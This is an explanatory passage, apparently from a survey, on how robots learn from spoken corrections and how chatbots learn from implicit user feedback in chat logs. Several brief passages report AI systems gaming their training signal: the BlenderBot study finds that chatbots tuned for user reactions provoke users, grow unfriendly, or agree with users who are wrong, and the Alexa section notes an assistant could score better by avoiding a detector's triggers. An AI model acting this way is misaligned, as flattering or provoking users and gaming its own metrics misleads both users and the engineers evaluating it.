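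On the real robot, emergency stops worked in all 30 trials and switching to a new task worked in 28 (93.3%). In the two failures, the model answered the user but didn't change what the robot was doing. Thirty successes in 30 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10%, which would be far too high for a safety feature. The success count also doesn't measure how quickly the arm stopped. The robot took 2.26 seconds on average to answer a question. The system also runs two copies of the model, which takes more computing power than running one.

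### When the correction fails

**Ambiguous references.** When the goal came only from the words, Sharma and colleagues' network always followed directions such as "go left" and commands to change speed. Success fell to 45% for "left of" an object and 20% for "behind" one. On the longest paths, "left of" succeeded 12% of the time. If a scene contained two identical objects, the network drew a path to each of them. Some LILAC users meant "rotate" or "tilt" from their own viewpoint, and others meant it from the robot's. LILAC also interprets each utterance separately, so it can't follow "no, the other way" or "undo that".

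Better language models can resolve some of these references from the conversation or the images, but the words may not contain enough information. *Gaze2Act* (2026) argues that language is often too imprecise and slow to control a robot in real time, for instance when the user wants one of several identical objects or changes their mind partway through. Converting the words into a marked region of the image doesn't help if they fit two regions. The paper's system therefore also gives the robot the direction of the user's gaze.

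In the LILAC study, the imitation model knocked over a cup, after which no correction could have saved the task. It is less clear how quickly Hi Robot responds. Liu and colleagues describe it as finishing its current step before adjusting to new instructions. Shi and colleagues describe it as generating a new command as soon as the user speaks, so the remaining delay probably comes from computing that command and finishing the batch of movements already under way.

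Stopping quickly is also easier than adjusting quickly. When VITA-E switches tasks, it first reverses its recent movements until the arm returns to its starting position. That is safe, but it would be a poor response to "a bit to the left". Liu and colleagues leave the correction of movements in progress to future work.

**Requests outside the robot's abilities.** On a real robot, Sharma and colleagues' system followed 17 of 20 instructions with new wording, but only 4 of 10 that mentioned new objects. It found a plate and a fork but not a banana or a screwdriver. LILAC replaces each utterance with the nearest one from its training data, which protects it from small changes in wording. But a user who asks for a movement LILAC has never learned will get control over a different one.

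Hi Robot's high-level model can make a similar mistake, because it learns what the low-level model can do only from its training examples. It might interpret a request correctly and still write a command that the robot can't carry out. VITA-E's training includes impossible requests, and its model correctly refused 90% of such requests, compared with 75% before training. Users can take over when a robot refuses, but if it substitutes a familiar movement, they may not notice until the arm is moving.

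## Making spoken corrections last in a robot

LILAC and the other systems that correct a robot in motion do not retain the correction afterwards. A correction lasts only if it changes the network that moves the arm, the model that decides what the arm should do next, or a set of notes that the robot consults. Researchers can also train a robot to learn more from each correction, so that it needs fewer. Most of the systems below date from 2023 and 2024 and rely on models that are now old, so their success rates do not show what current models could achieve.

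### Replacing the wrong movements

The network that controls a robot arm learns from pairs of observations and actions, so it can't learn directly from a correction like "move closer to the cup". In *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to convert such corrections into actions. Their system, OLAF, works in five steps.

1. The robot attempts a task while a user watches. If the robot seems about to fail, the user stops it and types what it should have done.
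2. OLAF assumes that the mistake happened just before the stop, because people take a second or two to notice an error and react. It leaves the earlier movements alone.
3. GPT-4 receives the correction, the positions of the robot and the objects as numbers, and a list of small movements, each along or around one axis. It picks the movement that best fits the correction.
4. OLAF adds that movement to every action the robot took just before the stop.
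5. The researchers retrain the network on these repaired runs and the original demonstrations, raising the probability of each action given what the robot had observed.

Suppose the gripper is at (21, 3, 90), a metal nut is at (−11, 13, 83), and the user types "You should aim at the nut to grasp it." A move of −20 along the first axis cuts the distance to the nut from 34 units to 17, more than any other movement on the list.

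Liu and colleagues retrained the network, which links each correction to what the robot saw at the time. If they had put the user's words in a prompt instead, the robot might have followed "move to the left" even when the cup was on the right. The retrained network also responds in less than 0.1 seconds, while a query to a large language model takes one to five seconds.

They tested OLAF on four simulated tasks, with 50 demonstrations and 100 further runs for each. The table shows success rates after retraining.

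| Movements before the stop | Moving a can | Threading | Placing a nut | Coffee machine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 73.6% | 53.3% | 41.0% | 16.0% | 46.0% |
| Repaired by GPT-4 without a comment | 81.3% | 51.0% | 44.0% | 45.3% | 55.4% |
| Repaired using a short comment | 82.6% | 51.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% | 57.4% |
| Repaired using a detailed comment | 84.6% | 60.5% | 59.0% | 51.0% | 63.8% |

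More than half of the 17.8-point gain came without any comment, mostly on the coffee machine, because GPT-4 already had the task and the location of every object. Short comments such as "Move closer to the cup" added only two points. Detailed comments that gave a direction added 8.4 points, so OLAF learned most when users did some of the spatial reasoning for GPT-4.

The first row describes a robot that trained on its own mistakes, so the table doesn't show how much OLAF improved on the original robot. Each network was tested only on the task it was trained on. OLAF needs the exact positions of objects and a hand-written description of each task, which would be hard to provide in an ordinary kitchen.

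### Retraining the model that gives the commands

In a robot like Hi Robot, a high-level model writes commands for a low-level one. A spoken correction already has the same form as those commands, so nobody has to convert it into movements. Shi, Hu and colleagues built their system in *Yell At Your Robot* (2024) around this.

To train the low-level model, operators controlled the robot by hand and named each movement aloud before making it. The high-level model uses recent camera images to pick a new command every four seconds. A user can say "stop" and give a different command, such as "move to the left", which goes straight to the low-level model. The system saves the user's command with the camera images, including those from the two seconds before the interruption. The researchers then retrain only the high-level model on these examples, so the robot learns when to give a command but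 learns no new movements.

In the tests, a two-armed robot had to pack a marker pen, a tape holder and a sponge into a small plastic bag, scoop three ingredients into a bag to make trail mix, and wipe 12 sticky gummy bears off a plate. The table shows how often it completed the whole task or, for the plate, the share of gummy bears it removed. The last two columns are ranges because they come from the smallest and largest gains at any stage of a task.

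| Task | Before corrections | With a person correcting | After retraining, without a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a bag | 0% | 25–50% | 20–45% |
| Making trail mix | 20% | 50–65% | 35–40% |
| Cleaning a plate | 60% | 75–85% | 75–85% |

Each result comes from 20 attempts, so one attempt changes the score by five percentage points in the first two tasks. The gains are still large, and they came from fairly little speech. Over two or three rounds, the researchers recorded 2,028 corrected segments for the bag, 292 for the trail mix and 348 for the plate. These segments amount to between 4% and 11% of the original training data, although the original data for the bag alone took 1,170 demonstrations.

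Before retraining, the high-level model rarely gave corrective commands, even though its training data contained them. Afterwards, it gave them on its own, such as "open the gripper wider" before trying again to grasp something. Shi and colleagues had removed the movements that came just before a correction in the original demonstrations, because the robot might otherwise learn to make mistakes on purpose. They tested the retrained robot only on the same three tasks.

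Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *RT-H*, used much shorter commands. Their robot first generates a phrase for its next movement, such as "move arm forward", and then works out the exact action from the phrase, the task and the camera image. For training, a program labeled 100,000 demonstrations with more than 2,500 different phrases based on how the arm had moved. The same phrase can produce different movements. Given "move arm left", the robot placed an oatmeal packet precisely above a bowl in one task and fitted a lid onto a jar in another.

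When the robot goes wrong, a person types a better phrase. Belkhale and colleagues collected 30 successful corrected runs for each of eight tasks and trained the model only to choose better phrases. Its average success rate rose from about 40% to about 63%, with ten attempts per task. The robot did worse on one task, where it often picked up the oatmeal packet and then got stuck repeating "close gripper", probably because that phrase was too common among the corrections.

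RT-H also handled new scenes and objects better than RT-2, an earlier model that predicts actions without the phrases. That advantage comes from the phrases in its original training, so it doesn't show that a correction carries over to new objects. Shi and colleagues point out that RT-H's corrections are limited to basic movements. Their own system accepts remarks such as "use the sponge to open the bag wider".

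### Writing the lesson down

A robot can store what it has learned as notes, without changing its weights. *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) presents DROC, a system that uses GPT-4 to interpret corrections, write notes and choose which notes to use later.

Suppose a user asks a one-armed robot to put scissors in a closed drawer, and the robot reaches for the scissors first. The user says, "You should open the drawer first." GPT-4 recognises this as a planning mistake, rewrites the plan and notes that the robot can hold only one thing at a time. The robot then misses the drawer handle, and the user says, "Move a little bit to the right" and "a bit more." GPT-4 treats these as adjustments to a single movement. Once the drawer opens, GPT-4 stores the grip position that worked and how far to pull.

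DROC has rules for interpreting the vague directions that confused earlier systems. Zha and colleagues noticed that people usually give directions relative to the object, so with a drawer, "move forward a bit" means move towards the drawer. DROC also scales "a little bit" to the size of the object.

For a new task, GPT-4 first selects past tasks with a similar description. If several match, DROC compares images of the objects and uses the note for the most similar-looking one. The images matter because a drawer with a horizontal handle needs a different grip from one with a knob, even though the instruction "open the drawer" is the same.

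The researchers tested five hand skills on a real arm, repeating each task three times with different objects or positions. DROC needed fewer than half as many corrections in the first round as a system that treated each correction as a new instruction, and few or none after two rounds. Notes from putting scissors in a drawer also reduced the corrections needed to put tape in one. All the corrections for these skills came from three of the researchers, who knew what the system could understand.

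For planning mistakes, the comparison system saved old plans and reused them without drawing a general lesson from them. The table shows the average number of corrections each system needed on a new but related task.

| What the robot had to remember | DROC | Reusing old plans |
|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| What the robot can physically do | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Common-sense rules | 0 | 1.5 |
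| Facts about the room | 0.5 | 1.5 |

These averages are rough because they come from three trials of each of seven scenarios. The robot did carry lessons from one task to another, which neither the OLAF nor the Yell At Your Robot experiments tested. For instance, a correction about putting shoes on a rack taught it that clothing of the same type belongs together, which it could reuse when sorting clothes onto a shelf. Notes can also mislead. "The white shelf is full" stops being true once someone clears the shelf, and a preference about one task may not hold for another.

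The 2024 method for learning from comparative comments stores a reward function, which can score movements that nobody has commented on. The function keeps only the effect of the user's words on the scores, not the words themselves, so a stored lesson is harder to read or delete than one of DROC's notes.

### Learning to need fewer corrections

A robot can also learn how to respond to corrections in general. Co-Reyes, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Guiding Policies with Language via Meta-Learning*, trained a neural network to do this in simulation. In one test, an agent had to find an object in a six-room building and carry it to a coloured square in another room. It couldn't see through closed doors, so it couldn't work out where to go from the instruction alone. After each attempt, a program generated a correction naming the first step the agent had missed, such as "enter the blue room".

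During training on 1,700 such tasks, the network received its previous attempts and the corrections, and learned to imitate an expert that could already solve the task. At test time, its weights stayed fixed and it had to use the corrections to solve new tasks. The table shows what share of the five steps it completed, on average, with different kinds of correction.

| Correction | After one | After five |
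|---|---|---|
| States the missed step | 46% | 82% |
| Gives the direction of the next goal | 24% | 56% |
| Only confirms or rejects, as in "you are in the wrong room" | 7% | 9% |

The agent completed 7% of the steps without corrections and 73% when it received all five steps in advance. Stating the steps one at a time eventually worked better. Yes-or-no corrections were almost useless, as the theory of hidden reasoning chains would predict. The agent also had to remember earlier corrections, because when it received only the latest one, it tended to undo its progress and completed 63% of the steps after five corrections.

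The agent completed 75% of the steps after five corrections, even with combinations of colour and shape that it had never seen in training. Standard reinforcement learning needed more than 1,000 attempts at each new task to reach a similar level. But the corrections came from a hand-written grammar and were always right.

In *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (Liang, Xia and colleagues, 2024), 35 people with no engineering background taught five kinds of simulated robot by chatting with PaLM 2, a Google language model. After each message, PaLM 2 wrote code that scored the robot's behaviour, for instance by how close its hand was to an apple, and a planner found movements with a high score. The user watched the result and could give up to seven rounds of feedback.

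The researchers then fine-tuned PaLM 2 on 299 successful conversations, training it to predict the rest of each conversation, including what the user would say. To answer a new user, the fine-tuned model generates eight possible continuations of the conversation, picks the one that reaches success in the fewest messages and sends its first piece of code. It repeats this after every reply. The approach borrows from model predictive control, in which a robot plans several steps ahead, takes only the first and then plans again.

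The table shows the results on 27 tasks that were not in the training data. The last column is the share of sessions that failed at first but succeeded after corrections.

| Method | Overall success | Success on the first instruction | First failures rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 without further training | 39.4% | 17.5% | 27% |
| PaLM 2 with similar past conversations in its prompt | 51.9% | 27.9% | 33% |
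| Fine-tuned on only the final code | 59.4% | 41.7% | 31% |
| Fine-tuned on whole conversations | 66.3% | 34.8% | 48% |

Training on the final code gave the best first attempts, but training on whole conversations made the model much better at using corrections. Liang and colleagues also report that corrections fell from 2.4 to 1.9. These figures count every message in a successful session, including the first instruction, so actual corrections fell from about 1.4 to 0.9.

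When the researchers trained on three of the robots and tested on the other two, success still rose by 31.5 points. On two real robots, average success rose from 54% to 75% across eight tasks, with four or five attempts at each. Success improved on three of the tasks and didn't change on the other five.

Part of the method's success came from imitating good teachers. The researchers labelled the conversations of the ten most successful users, and the model then treated every new user as one of them. On the two robots tested, leaving out the label lowered success on new tasks by 10.5 points. A second round of training, with conversations from the improved models, brought no further gain. Training on failed conversations as well as successful ones gave much worse results, so the method does not learn from conversations in which the user gave up.

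### Speaking or taking over the controls

Someone who sees a robot make a mistake can also take control and show it the right movement, usually with a 3D mouse or a virtual-reality controller. In the OLAF experiments, networks trained on these takeovers averaged 87.4% on the four simulated tasks, compared with 63.8% for networks trained on detailed comments alone. The takeover method, Sirius, gives more weight to the person's movements and less to the robot's actions just before the takeover. Adding OLAF's repaired movements raised its average only to 88.3%.

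On a real robot arm, combining comments and takeovers raised success from 35.3% to 73.5% on one task and from 52.9% to 70.6% on another, with 34 attempts each. The baseline simply imitated the same runs, including the mistakes. A method such as Sirius might have achieved much of that gain without the comments.

Belkhale and colleagues found the opposite. After 30 takeover runs per task, RT-2's average success rate fell from 25% to 13%, while the same number of typed corrections raised RT-H's by about 23 points. They suspect there were too few takeovers and the person's movements were too unlike the robot's training data. With typed corrections, the robot still moves in its own way, so the new examples resemble the old ones.

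The amount of earlier training probably explains part of the disagreement. The OLAF networks started with only 50 demonstrations of a single task, so 100 takeover runs added a lot to their training. RT-2 had learned from 100,000 demonstrations of many tasks. The two studies also trained on the takeovers in different ways, and Belkhale and colleagues compared two robot models.

Verbal corrections are easier to give than takeovers or physical guidance. A PhD student with robotics experience performed the takeovers for OLAF, while an undergraduate without any wrote the comments. In Bucker and colleagues' study, people also fixed a path faster with commands than by guiding the arm. In Liang and colleagues' study, exchanges took a median of 56 seconds, and users spent most of that time watching the robot rather than speaking.

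But words are imprecise, and a robot can only act on them if it already knows a suitable movement. In the bag-packing task, the tape holder has to fit through an opening with about 2 millimetres to spare, and spoken corrections don't specify movements that precisely. Even with a person correcting it, the robot packed all three items in at most half of its attempts. Shi and colleagues concluded that further progress would have to come from a better low-level model, which spoken corrections don't train. By contrast, a person who takes control of the robot can demonstrate a movement it has never made.

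Low-level models have since improved, and most of Hi Robot's remaining failures came from its high-level model. Methods like Yell At Your Robot retrain the high-level model, so spoken corrections may help newer robots more. Hi Robot learned from invented remarks, not from what its users said.

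## Finding feedback in ordinary conversations

The people who corrected the robots had agreed to supervise them, but most people who use a chatbot or a voice assistant only want an answer. Stopping them to ask for a rating can be disruptive, as *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) notes, so engineers look for implicit feedback, meaning signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in what users say or do next. The paper reports mixed results from training on unprompted feedback.

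### The signals and what else they could mean

The table lists the common signals, with invented messages that might follow a summary of the tenant's post. Each signal can also have a cause unrelated to the quality of the answer.

| Signal | Sample message | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "Summarise the post again, with what the landlord promised." | It is a new request that resembles the last one |
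| Interrupting | "Stop," spoken over the assistant's reply | The user has heard enough |
| Pointing out an error, with a fix | "No, the landlord had already agreed." | The user is mistaken |
| Pointing out an error, without a fix | "That's wrong." | The user is mistaken |
| Asking for clarification | "Did he agree in writing?" | A good answer made the user curious |
| Thanking | "Great, thanks!" | The user is being polite |
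| Giving up | "Forget it," or no further message | The user has what they need |

Some clues come from the system, such as a reply of "I don't know that one" or no reply at all. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a tool for finding faults in AI agents, also counts errors in the programs that an agent calls. A language model reads the whole record of a session and judges whether the user was dissatisfied, answering yes or no with a confidence score. Positive signs also include more than thanks. The categories in *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) include the user learning something, following the assistant's advice and joking with it.

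A model can often recognise a complaint about its response even when it can't do the task. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2025) explains that such signals don't depend on the task and use a fairly narrow range of language. For example, "That's wrong" means much the same after a poem as after a tax calculation.

The message a user sends after a chatbot's reply is most informative when the user knows to comment on that reply. Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, trained a program to judge whether a reply had satisfied the user. When users had to explain what was wrong with bad replies, giving the program their next message raised its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on satisfied and dissatisfied users, from about 75% to about 95%. With ordinary users, who didn't have to explain, a similar measure rose only from 64.8 to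 71.2. Part of the difference is probably because the researchers hadn't trained the program on ordinary users' conversations.

### The voice-assistant framework of 2020

A voice assistant interprets each request as a domain such as music, an intent such as playing a song, and details such as the singer's name. In *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*, Park, Li and colleagues (2020) at Amazon used the behaviour of Alexa's users to correct these interpretations without human labels. They identified which requests to fix from users' dissatisfaction and used rephrased requests to work out the corrections.

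Suppose someone asks, "What's the weather at Mission Beach today?" and the assistant replies that there aren't any missions near Long Beach. The user tries again with "What's the weather in San Diego?" and gets a forecast. The framework would then treat a weather request as the right interpretation of the first question too. It works in five steps.

1. One program tags the requests in a period's traffic, such as a week, that seem to have left the user dissatisfied. Another tags rephrasings. Both had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, above 0.70 out of 1.
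2. A network learns to predict the dissatisfaction tags from the information that the assistant had when it interpreted the request. If a user cancelled because the doorbell rang, nothing in that information would predict it. The engineers keep only the failures that the network predicts with high confidence, since these are probably systematic.
3. A second network learns from more than 8 million pairs, each made up of a failed request and a rephrasing that worked. Its task is to pick out the interpretation that worked from a list that also contains wrong ones.
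4. For each failure kept in step 2, the second network chooses the best of the assistant's own candidate interpretations. This also covers failures that the user never rephrased.
5. The engineers train a final network to reorder the candidates. Of more than 10 million training examples, about 300,000 have a corrected interpretation, and the rest keep the original one.

Human annotators checked the intermediate steps. They attributed 14.3% of the failures tagged in step 1 to a misunderstood request, compared with 39.0% of those kept by the step 2 filter. The filter helped, but most of the remaining failures still had another cause or no clear one. Of 1,000 corrected interpretations, the annotators judged 399 better than the original and 77 worse.

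The updated assistant gave the same ranking as the old one more than 99% of the time. Park and colleagues sampled 2,000 requests on which the two differed, and annotators preferred the new interpretation in 367 cases and the old one in 196, a net gain of 171, or 8.5% of the sample. Since the two assistants differed on fewer than 1% of requests, the net gain overall was fewer than one request in a thousand. The gain was statistically significant in five of the ten domains. The improvements were deliberately small, because a production system handles tens of millions of requests a week and the engineers can repeat the procedure weekly.

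In a live test on more than 100 million requests, the share of changed requests that left users dissatisfied fell from 72.9% to 42.2%. Annotators found a much smaller gain. The same kind of program that supplied the training labels also measured the live result, so an assistant could score better by avoiding whatever triggers that program. The annotators' figure is therefore safer to rely on.

Some of the losses show how the update can favor common requests over rare ones. One user asked for "Wings of Fire" while trying out free content of one type, and the updated assistant switched to another type of media. Park and colleagues suspect that most people who make that request want the second type.

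### Extracting feedback from chat logs

A chatbot has no fixed list of interpretations to choose from, so engineers first have to find the feedback in the text. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) did this with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of one million conversations with 25 language models. They adapted categories from *Learning From Free-Text Human Feedback* (Petrak, Moosavi and colleagues, 2023) and added one for positive comments. Their five categories match those in the table above but leave out interrupting and giving up, because the researchers wanted only feedback they could point to in the text.

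One of the researchers read the first 300 conversations with more than one user message. After she removed offensive and non-English ones, 223 remained, and 77 of them (35%) contained feedback. She found 101 cases of feedback: 37 rephrasings, 24 requests for clarification, 18 errors pointed out with a fix, 13 errors pointed out without one, and 9 positive comments. A second person checked part of the sample. The two agreed on what counted as feedback with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When both saw feedback, they chose the same category 79% of the time.

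The researchers then gave Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, the conversations and a description of the categories. The model had to quote each piece of feedback and name its category, and a program discarded any quotation that didn't appear in the user's messages. The table compares the model's annotations with the human ones.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Feedback cases the annotator found | 101 |
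| Cases the model reported | 134 |
| Reported cases that matched the annotator's | 58 |
| Precision (58 of 134) | 43% |
| Recall (58 of 101) | 57% to 58% |
| Matching cases with the right category as well | 38 |

More than half of Mixtral's reports were therefore wrong by the annotator's strict standard, which counted a report only if the quoted words lay inside the annotator's passage and were at least half as long as that passage. Some errors were debatable. For example, after a model explained how it worked, a user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral took this as a request for missing information, while the annotator took it as a new question. Mixtral never confused praise with complaints.

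The categories were essential. When the researchers asked only for passages that revealed how satisfied the user was, the model returned 693 passages, none of which matched the annotator's. Asking for a confidence rating didn't help, because the model gave more than 96% of its reports the top score.

Across the whole collection, the method flagged 173,859 pieces of feedback in 115,312 conversations. If its precision stayed at 43%, about 75,000 were genuine. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that even this noisy data is useful. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,448 exchanges that had drawn positive comments, and GPT-4 judged its answers better than the original model's 78% of the time. But fine-tuning on the same number of randomly chosen chats gave 75%, so most of the gain came from training on chats of any kind. Adding complaints through a form of preference training raised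 the 78% to 79%.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), by the same researchers, keeps the categories but replaces Mixtral, now an old model, with a newer one. It also adds a filter because only about half of the extracted complaints seemed valid for all users.

### How false alarms spoil a set of complaints

A detector that rarely makes a mistake can still produce a set of mostly false complaints if real ones are rare. Let r be the share of messages that are complaints, s the share of complaints the detector catches, and f the share of other messages it flags by mistake. The share of flagged messages that are real complaints is

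precision = (r × s) / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

The table uses 10,000 messages and a detector that catches 80% of complaints and wrongly flags 5% of everything else.

| Messages that are complaints | Complaints caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |
| 500 (5%) | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| 100 (1%) | 80 | 495 | 14% |

The detector's error rates are the same in every row. In the last row, training a model to avoid every flagged answer would discourage 495 acceptable answers along with 80 bad ones. Getting back to 80% precision would require cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.2%.

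Overall accuracy hides this problem. In *WildFeedback*, GPT-4 agreed with expert annotators on satisfaction signals 91.7% of the time, but its precision and recall were both around 73%. These figures imply that only about 15% of the messages contained such a signal, so a program that never reported one would have been right about 85% of the time.

False alarms do the most harm when they are systematic. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 824 messages from people who had marked which ChatGPT replies dissatisfied them. The researchers measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly a detector's average precision across thresholds. Random guessing would score 17.8%, because 17.8% of the messages followed a marked reply.

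GPT-5.1 scored 25.9% when it read only the user's message. Its score fell to 19.9%, close to chance, when it also read the reply the user was responding to, although the added context should have helped. In one case, a programmer pasted in a line of code after receiving an explanation of how to build a search function, and GPT-5.1 apparently mistook the change of subject for a complaint. A chatbot trained on such labels would learn to avoid answers that were good enough for the user to move on.

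Small models trained on part of the data did better, at up to about 33%, though messages from the same conversation could appear in both the training and test sets. The task is difficult partly because users don't always express their dissatisfaction. One user asked for ten more unusual uses for a brick, marked the answer as unsatisfactory, and then wrote only "5 more".

### Users who don't complain

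All these methods can find only the feedback that users leave. In an earlier count, a sample of 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019 contained 48 errors by the chatbot and only 11 pieces of feedback from users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that feedback was more than twice as common in newer conversations, but nobody had marked the errors in those, so the share of errors that users let pass is unknown.

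Many users never send a second message. Only 334,319 of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M went beyond the first exchange. The rest include people who got what they wanted and people who gave up, and the text doesn't show which are which.

Training can treat a user's silence as approval. Park and colleagues' framework keeps the assistant's original interpretation of a request as the correct answer whenever the user shows no sign of dissatisfaction, so if a user leaves without complaining about a mistake, the mistake becomes a training target.

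Differences in how often users complain also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose an assistant gives bad answers to 10% of 1,000 requests from one group and 20% of 1,000 requests from another. If the first group complains about half of its bad answers and the second about a tenth, the log contains 50 complaints from the first group and 20 from the second. Engineers who relied on the log would work on the first group's problems, although the second group received twice as many bad answers.

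Groups may also complain in different ways. Saito and colleagues found that in English, comparing a message with the user's previous one made dissatisfaction easier to detect, because annoyed users often changed their style. The comparison did not consistently help in Polish, Spanish or Japanese. The detector missed the dissatisfaction of a Polish user who repeated a request almost word for word. A Japanese user who wrote "No, that's the one currently airing" had not marked the previous reply as unsatisfactory. The samples included only 20 conversations in Polish, 26 in Japanese and 6 in Spanish, so these differences could reflect individual habits or the small samples rather than language or culture.

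### Which conversations a provider may use

A provider's own rules determine which of these conversations reach its training data. Under *How your data is used to improve model performance*, as it stood in August 2026, OpenAI may train on what people write in ChatGPT on personal accounts unless they opt out. Sharing is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to the OpenAI help page *What if I want to keep my history on*. Users can switch it off under "Improve the model for everyone" in the data settings, but this covers only new conversations. OpenAI doesn't train on Temporary Chats.

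If someone who has opted out of training clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, including anything personal that came before the rated answer. The company takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. It doesn't specify whether it treats a follow-up message such as "that's wrong" as feedback or as more text.

OpenAI does not train on data from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API unless the organisation opts in, so by default its training data excludes complaints that employees make through these accounts.

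## Training on what users say after deployment

After engineers find feedback in a chat log, they have to turn it into a training signal. Early chatbots learned to predict users' corrections, and later systems scored replies by how users reacted to them. Recent methods build preference pairs from follow-up messages or use the user's next message for self-distillation. These methods have raised benchmark scores, but researchers disagree about how much the content of users' complaints contributes to these gains.

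### Asking the user for a better reply

In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a "self-feeding" chatbot that asked for a correction whenever a user seemed dissatisfied. The chatbot made small talk, choosing each reply from about 128,000 messages that people had written. After initial training on human conversations, it collected new examples in four steps.

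1. A network receives the conversation, including the user's latest message, and estimates how satisfied the user is on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. If the estimate is above 0.5, the program saves the user's message as an example of a good thing to say at that point.
3. If the estimate is lower, the chatbot asks, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and the program saves the answer.
4. From time to time, engineers retrain the chatbot on both sets of messages.

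The chatbot learns to choose the messages saved in step 2 as its own replies. It learns only to predict the answers saved in step 3, as in Weston's forward prediction, because many of them wouldn't work as replies. In a sample of 200 answers, 53% could have been used word for word as replies. The rest included suggestions, lists of options and instructions such as "answer the question about having children!"

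The table shows how often the chatbot picked the right reply out of 20 candidates, for different numbers of human conversation examples it had started with.

| Examples added after deployment | 20,000 human examples | 131,000 human examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 44.7% |
| 60,000 messages from satisfied users | 35.4% | 45.0% |
| 60,000 corrections | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| Both | 39.7% | 46.3% |

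On average, 20,000 corrections helped about as much as 60,000 messages from satisfied users, probably because every correction concerned a mistake the chatbot had made. The gains were much smaller when the chatbot started with more human examples. Training it on its own replies made it worse. Even when the program kept only the replies users seemed to like, accuracy fell from 30.3% to 22.7%.

Detecting dissatisfaction from the user's message worked much better than asking for help whenever the chatbot was unsure what to say. With 1,000 rated examples, the satisfaction network reached an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.56 for the uncertainty-based method. In small talk, a chatbot may be unsure because several replies would be fine.

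The users were paid crowdworkers, and ordinary users may be less willing to answer the chatbot's question. Step 2 also depends on the user and the chatbot writing the same kind of message. In small talk, a user's message is a good example of how the chatbot could reply, but a tenant who asks for a summary doesn't write one, so her messages can't serve as examples.

In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues presented JUICER, a framework that turns users' complaints into usable replies. Few users rate a chatbot's replies, so a satisfaction classifier, trained on the ratings that exist, labels the rest as good or bad. A second model, the reply corrector, learns to map bad replies to good ones. Adding the corrected replies to the training data improved the chatbot, and also using the bad replies as examples of what to avoid improved it further. The corrector does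 the same job as the refiner in ILF, but in JUICER a classifier decides which replies need correcting.

### Scoring replies by the user's reaction

Users also react in ways that don't describe a fault, such as writing a long or cheerful answer, or leaving. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such reactions could improve BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta. The study used 3.1 million of the chatbot's messages and as many from users, collected between August 2022 and January 2023.

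For each kind of reaction, they trained a classifier to predict whether a reply would produce it. The classifier received only the conversation up to and including the chatbot's reply, because the user hasn't reacted yet when the chatbot has to choose. With its weights unchanged, the chatbot then wrote 20 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest score.

Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the original chatbot's. The lead in the table is the share of comparisons the chosen replies won minus the share they lost. GPT-3.5 judged whether replies were controversial or unfriendly, and it agreed with the researchers more than 90% of the time on questions like these.

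| Reaction the classifier predicted | Lead over the original | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user replied | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user wrote at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The user wrote at least 5 words and was not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| The user wrote at least 5 words and was joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

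Choosing replies that kept the user talking gave the worst results, and Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot provoked people into answering. Choosing replies predicted to draw long answers gave the largest lead but also made the chatbot more unfriendly, possibly because angry users may write at length. Choosing replies predicted to draw joyful answers halved the share of controversial replies, but the researchers point out that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects such as injustice or a bad day at work. A chatbot can also keep users happy by agreeing with them when they are wrong.

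All the reactions led the chatbot to ask for information more often, raising the share of replies that did so from 32.5% to between 41% and 60%. Part of that increase seems to come simply from choosing among candidate replies, because picking the most probable one, without any signal from users, raised the share to 43%.

### Preference pairs from follow-up messages

A reaction score doesn't record what the user wanted changed. *WildFeedback*, from Microsoft and several universities, describes a way to keep some of that information by building preference pairs from conversations. The conversations came from WildChat, a collection that people contributed to in return for free access to ChatGPT. GPT-4 checked 148,715 conversations with more than one exchange for signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction, and found dissatisfaction in 13,582 and satisfaction in 5,447.

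Suppose a user responds to the rent summary with "Shorter, and say what the landlord agreed to." GPT-4 condenses this into a preference, such as "The user wants brief summaries that include the landlord's promise." It then answers the original request with that preference in its instructions. The new answer is paired with the one that drew the complaint, with the new one marked as preferred. This produced 20,281 pairs.

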